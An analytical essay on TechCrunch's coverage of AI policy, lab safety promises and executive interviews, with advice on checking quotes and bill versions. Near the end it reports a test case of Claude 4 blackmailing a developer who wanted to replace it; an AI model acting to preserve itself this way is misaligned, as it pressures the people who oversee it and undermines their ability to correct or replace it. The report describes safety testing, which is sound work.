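Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also exempted risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally from the public disclosure rules. Companies instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. In hindsight this was an important concession, because the incidents that MacCarthy and Beier describe involve models that no outsider could yet use. "Landmark" was a fair word for the first American state law of its kind, but a reader couldn't learn from it how much lawmakers had removed.

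### Does TechCrunch have a stance on catastrophic risk?

Zeff's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* (January 2025) comes closest to a general verdict. It describes how warnings about AI gained political influence in 2023 and lost it in 2024, as investors and technology companies campaigned against SB 1047 and Donald Trump won the election. Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. Opponents claimed, for instance, that developers could go to prison under it, and Zeff cited a rebuttal from the think tank Brookings. During the debate, Brookings had urged Newsom to judge the bill by its text, not by its "popular misrepresentations".

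The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gave nearly the opposite explanation in *2024*, an essay on the technology policy blog Techdirt. Weiss-Blatt argued that the movement had caused its own defeat by frightening people into supporting extreme, vaguely written rules that policymakers later regretted. The essay's best evidence is a list of old proposals. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had exceeded without disaster. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the EU AI Act's lead author, who said that Europe had perhaps set the regulatory bar too high.

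This evidence supports the charge that some safety groups overreached, but it doesn't explain the veto well. SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher than 10^23, and the bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Polls don't show a clear public backlash either. A pro-regulation institute found about 70% support among Californians in late August 2024, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28%. Each described the bill in terms that favored its own side. Zeff's account fits the legislative record better, although "stifled" overstates the industry's role in a decision that one governor made for several reasons.

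Both writers treated 2024 as more of a turning point than it was. Besides SB 53, New York adopted its own law on frontier models in December 2025, and Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits in September 2026. That same week, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios, covered scientists' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Both sides were also still spending money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content, while political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and others attacked "doomers". The word "stifled" is therefore out of date, as is Weiss-Blatt's view that the panic had peaked, but Weiss-Blatt's forecast of an intense fight in the states has held up.

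Zeff's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (October 2025) covered a more hostile phase of the dispute. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller rivals. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had defended sending legal demands for documents to safety nonprofits that criticized the company. Kwon said OpenAI was suspicious about who was funding and coordinating them during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Several nonprofit leaders spoke to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

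Their fear is evidence that the pressure was having an effect, but it doesn't prove the pressure was meant to intimidate them. The question about funding is also legitimate, since a few wealthy donors support much of the movement. One of the largest, Open Philanthropy, told Fortune (2025) that it backs "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential in the technology. Readers can't judge from any of this whether the groups' arguments are right.

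These articles don't add up to a single position on catastrophic risk. Zeff's verbs, "stifled" and "spooks", make the industry look like the aggressor, while "doom movement" is closer to the language of that movement's opponents. The articles all focus on who is winning, and the current desk has kept that focus. Bellan's *The race to regulate AI has sparked a new federal vs. state showdown* (November 2025) is about which level of government should make the rules. Bellan has also covered current harms, as in *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images as California AG launches probe* (January 2026). These stories are good for following the politics, but TechCrunch rarely weighs the evidence on how likely a catastrophe is, so readers who want to know that will need technical research.

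### Reports on the labs' own safety work

TechCrunch has done more original work on whether companies keep their safety promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. In *OpenAI created a team to control 'superintelligent' AI — then let it wither, source says* (May 2024), Kyle Wiggers reported that OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for even a fraction of that computing power.

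The headline cites a single source, which on its own was a thin basis for a serious charge. Three days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported much the same in Fortune, citing about six people. They said the team never came close to getting 20%. One added that OpenAI had never specified how to calculate the figure, which could have meant an equal share each year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Wiggers's source may be among the six, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. They also had good reasons to stay anonymous, including the risk of losing their OpenAI shares.

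OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already answered public criticism from Jan Leike, the team's departing co-leader, by promising to keep "elevating our safety work". In the parts of their statement that Kahn quotes, they do not dispute the account of the computing power. The story also changed slightly as it spread. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which credits TechCrunch, has a subheading that refers to promised "funding", although OpenAI had promised computing power.

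Wiggers's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (April 2025) relied on a public document and outside specialists, not a secret source. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and the specialists told Wiggers that it was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its commitments. The report didn't mention Google's own framework for spotting dangerous capabilities. Google said that it tests its models before release, including with simulated attacks, and that a report on a smaller model was coming soon. That may well have been true, but the specialists were complaining that outsiders couldn't check it.

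Zeff's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (July 2025) warrants more cautious reading because the critics worked for xAI's competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks, who also advised xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI hadn't published the results. Anyone could confirm that the report was missing, whatever the critics' rivalry with xAI. "Reckless" is still the researchers' word, and Zeff noted that OpenAI and Google had also published safety reports late or not at all. xAI published a report for Grok 4 that August, so the complaint is accurate only as of July.

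### Checks for a policy story

It helps to start with the bill's current version. *Bill Texts* (2024), a page on the American legislation tracker LegiScan, lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August 2024, before the final one. Official summaries also go out of date. One California Assembly analysis has outside audits starting in 2028, but under the final text they would have started in 2026.

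Readers can then compare the article's date with the bill's history and look for a note that the writer has updated the article. An update may add the latest vote but keep a quotation about an older version of the bill, as happened with Nixon's remark in the SB 1047 explainer.

It also helps to separate the reporter's framing from the claims of the people quoted. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) covered the same dispute in the same month as Zeff's explainer. Its headline focuses on the industry's campaign against the bill, while Zeff's gives the bill's aim and then the industry's warning. Neither headline is false. With either framing, Meta's claim that the bill would deter innovation is a prediction by a company the bill would have regulated, so a citation should attribute it to Meta, not to TechCrunch or The Markup.

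## What its interviews, conferences and podcast add

TechCrunch's reporters also interview AI executives in public, on conference stages and podcasts. Most people see only a single sentence from these interviews, quoted in another outlet. They can often check the quote against a recording, which they can't do with an unnamed source. A much-quoted January 2023 interview with Sam Altman shows how much readers can learn by checking, starting with who held the event.

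### Sam Altman at StrictlyVC

Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT came out. The interview should be credited to StrictlyVC, which Loizos had founded in 2013 and which held the event. The video's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part one*, calls it "our StrictlyVC event". TechCrunch's link to the interview was Loizos, who was already one of its editors. According to Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* (2023), she ran StrictlyVC alone, with income from sponsors, until Yahoo bought it in August 2023. Loizos dates the sale to September in *About Connie*, perhaps because the deal closed then.

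Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) has a machine transcript of the second half of the interview, which was about OpenAI. Altman said he was confused that ChatGPT had surprised people. Developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. Nobody quite did, so OpenAI built its own. One likely reason, which he didn't mention, is that OpenAI's rules had long barred developers from making many kinds of open-ended chatbot.

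Altman argued that releasing ChatGPT would let the public and policymakers get used to weak systems while the stakes were low, instead of meeting a very powerful one all at once. He also promised that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". But he welcomed competition, at least until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and competition gives every company a reason to release sooner. Within four weeks, Microsoft had announced a chatbot in its Bing search engine and Google its own chatbot, Bard.

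He gave no date for GPT-4, which came out two months later, and said a chart on Twitter comparing it with GPT-3.5 was wrong. He said people who expected AGI from GPT-4 were "begging to be disappointed".

On regulation, Altman wanted society to set broad, absolute limits on what AI may do and let users decide the rest. Each user might write a few pages about their values for the AI to follow. He didn't say what the limits should be, so his answer is consistent with supporting or opposing almost any bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year.

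### Checking "lights out for all of us"

The interview's most famous line came after an audience member, rather than Loizos, asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the good case was almost too good to imagine, with AI helping to discover more in a year than humanity had in 70,000 years. He thought it important to mention the bad case too, which he said "is like lights out for all of us".

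In the Fortune article *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, Bove (2023) quotes Altman differently, as saying "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us." The same wording appears in the Fortune magazine feature that Bove drew on, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. In the transcript, Altman says "I think" in an aside about what was important to say, and "worst case" is the questioner's phrase. Neither article names StrictlyVC, which makes the recording harder to find.

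If anything, the new wording makes the remark milder. Many technologies have a terrible worst case that is very unlikely, whereas "the bad case" sounds like what happens if things go wrong at all. Bove made a more serious mistake by writing that Altman called the future of AI a toss-up, when Altman gave no odds.

Bove's article also leaves out what Altman said next. In the short term, he was more worried about "accidental misuse" by someone with a very powerful system. "It's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil," he said. He added that nobody could overstate the importance of work on safety and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and he wanted much more of it. Readers might think he was predicting a robot uprising if they saw only the headline, or dismissing the danger if they saw only the remark about evil.

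In the same answer, Altman said that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe AGI. People who work on AI safety objected that this misrepresents them. Their main worry is that a capable system will pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, which it could do without being evil. Speculating about their psychology doesn't answer that worry. Altman had a point, since some of their arguments do rely on analogies with humans, and he may be right that misuse will do more harm at first, though that period could be very short. The two dangers also overlap, because if thieves run a stolen model recklessly, the worst damage may be something they didn't intend.

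Altman also claimed that improving AI's capabilities and aligning it are "almost the same thing", which is only partly right. Training models on human feedback has made them both more useful and better behaved. But the models of 2023 were too weak to kill everyone, and making them stronger faster mainly means that alignment has to work sooner.

### Disrupt and TechCrunch Sessions: AI

TechCrunch's largest conference is Disrupt, held annually in San Francisco. The 2026 edition ran from 13 to 15 October, according to Moscone Center's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, and included Startup Battlefield, a pitch contest for young companies. Robot.com's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, an event guide, gives TechCrunch's own figures of more than 10,000 attendees and more than 250 sessions on six stages.

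TechCrunch Sessions: AI, a smaller event, took place on 5 June 2025 at the University of California, Berkeley. GovEvents' *TC Sessions* lists tickets from $99 for students who booked early to $600 for standard general admission. Companies also went to promote themselves. MySQL's *TechCrunch Sessions* invited people to the database maker's booth and to a session on building AI applications. Some exhibitors have other aims. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, advertised a booth at Disrupt to talk about privacy and free expression.

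Executives' remarks at these events sometimes become news. At Disrupt in October 2024, Devin Coldewey asked Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, how his company defined plagiarism. News Corp had just sued Perplexity, and The New York Times had demanded that Perplexity stop using its articles. Srinivas had no definition ready and suggested asking Perplexity.

Al-Sibai retold the exchange in Futurism, with credit to TechCrunch, under the headline *Perplexity AI CEO Sputters When Asked to Define “Plagiarism” Onstage*. The headline describes Srinivas's manner, but he did go on to answer, saying that Perplexity always cites its sources, claims no ownership of the content and summarizes it much as journalists do. Publishers dispute this, and citing an article doesn't settle whether a company may copy it. Still, his answer was more useful than his blog post from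 the week before, which accused the publishers of wishing the technology didn't exist.

At Sessions: AI in 2025, Maxwell Zeff interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic had just cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reported his remark as confirmation that the takeover was the main reason for the cutoff.

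That goes a little further than the interview. In the transcript, *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), Kaplan first blames a shortage of computing power and brings up OpenAI only after Zeff presses him. He doesn't rank the two reasons, though The Decoder may well be right about the main one. The article also puts "lasting partnerships" in quotation marks, but that phrase isn't in the transcript, where Kaplan speaks of customers who would "sustainably be working with us". OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through.

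Garrett Langley, chief executive of Flock Safety, spoke at Disrupt on 14 October 2026. Flock makes license plate readers for police, and days earlier a judge had ruled that one police search with its system was unconstitutional mass surveillance. That month Langley said, apparently at Disrupt, that Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse. *Flock layoffs follow ‘the most challenging’ year, say its co-founders* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim in December, when Flock laid off about 28% of its staff. Companies rarely admit this kind of thing in a press release. Flock may still have responded to the dozens of known abuse cases with milder penalties than ending a contract.

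### The conflict of interest, and how hard the questions were

Well-known executives on stage help TechCrunch sell event tickets and booths, and its reporters also cover those executives' companies. A guest who expects harsh treatment can decline the invitation. Events became more important to the site's plans under Loizos, who wanted to expand them, as Axios reported in 2023.

Zeff's session with Kaplan is good evidence that reporters can still ask hard questions. By a rough count, nine and a half of its 26 minutes covered subjects Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, including its competition with its own customers and possible retaliation from the Trump administration. Other questions were friendlier. Zeff said he liked talking to Claude but not to Apple's Siri, and asked whether Apple might use Anthropic's model.

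Kaplan's answers were often weaker than the questions. Reddit had sued Anthropic that week, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its site more than 100,000 times after saying it would stop. When Zeff asked whether this was true, Kaplan wouldn't discuss the lawsuit but said Anthropic respects robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may collect from a website. Zeff then asked how training on such data could be fair use (copying that copyright law allows without permission) when Google and OpenAI were paying Reddit for it. Kaplan repeated that Anthropic obeys robots.txt.

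That didn't answer the question, because a site's owner may deserve payment even if the site didn't block the program. Zeff's argument also had a gap, because the deals don't prove that the law requires payment. A company may pay for data to get better access or avoid a lawsuit.

Kaplan did better when Zeff raised a case of Claude 4 blackmailing a developer who wanted to replace it. He explained that this had happened only in a test, one of thousands meant to provoke bad behavior, and that Anthropic had described it in a 120-page report, which readers can check. When asked about policy, he said more than once that it wasn't his job. TechCrunch would probably have learned more about Anthropic's politics from someone who worked on policy.

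Loizos was gentler with Altman. When he said that OpenAI used outside auditors, she moved on to GPT-4's release date without asking who the auditors were or what they had found. She did ask whether OpenAI's technology was coming to Bing and Office. Altman said she knew he couldn't comment and asked why she had raised it, and she replied that she had to try.

Zeff and Coldewey's interviews may not be typical, because other outlets pick up sharp exchanges and ignore dull ones. Transcripts also don't show which critics TechCrunch didn't invite. But commercial pressure doesn't only favor soft questions, since the exchange with Srinivas brought TechCrunch attention. On balance the interviews are worth having, because the audience can see an executive refuse to answer on stage, while a written statement can leave the subject out.

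### The Equity podcast

On the podcast Equity, TechCrunch's reporters informally discuss news about startups and investors. It is useful for learning how they interpret a story, but less useful as a source for figures, because a reporter may offer a guess in conversation that they would cut from a written article.

Episodes also go out of date with nothing to tell listeners so. One from September 2025 discussed SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. Anything said on the show earlier that month was about a bill he could still have vetoed. TechCrunch can add a note to an old article, but people who download an old episode will probably hear it unchanged.

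According to Roush, Theresa Loconsolo, the producer who lost her job in December 2026, researched, directed, recorded and edited Equity, and worked on its move to video "last summer". She also helped with other TechCrunch podcasts, such as Found and Build Mode, and engineered live recordings at Disrupt. Her departure doesn't mean that Equity is ending, because TechCrunch could give her work to someone else, but the podcast's future was unclear as of the first week of December.

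### Checks for spoken material

The recording is the best source, because transcripts contain errors. The transcript of Altman's interview doesn't label the speakers, so a question can look like part of his answer. It also turns "Anthropic, a rival" into "anthropic arrival". The transcript of Kaplan's session does label the speakers, but it runs his best-known line, about selling Claude to OpenAI, into Zeff's question, so anyone who copied it from there would attribute it to the reporter.

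The same interview may exist in several versions. StrictlyVC put the Altman interview on YouTube in two parts and also released it as a StrictlyVC Download podcast episode, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI*, which opens with comments by Loizos's co-host, Alex Gove. Time stamps from one version won't match the other. Dates can also differ, and Hello AI Forum dates the interview to 19 January, a week after the event and probably the day the video came out.

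It's worth listening to the whole question and answer, and any follow-up, before using a quotation. Altman took several sentences to explain his view of the danger, and Kaplan gave his reasons for cutting off Windsurf over three turns.

The last thing to check is who paid for the session. Labels such as "presented by" or "in partnership with" usually mean a sponsor paid. MySQL's session at Berkeley was probably included with its booth, and a company's talk on how to build things with its own product is marketing. Kaplan's session was on the same program, but a reporter chose the questions.
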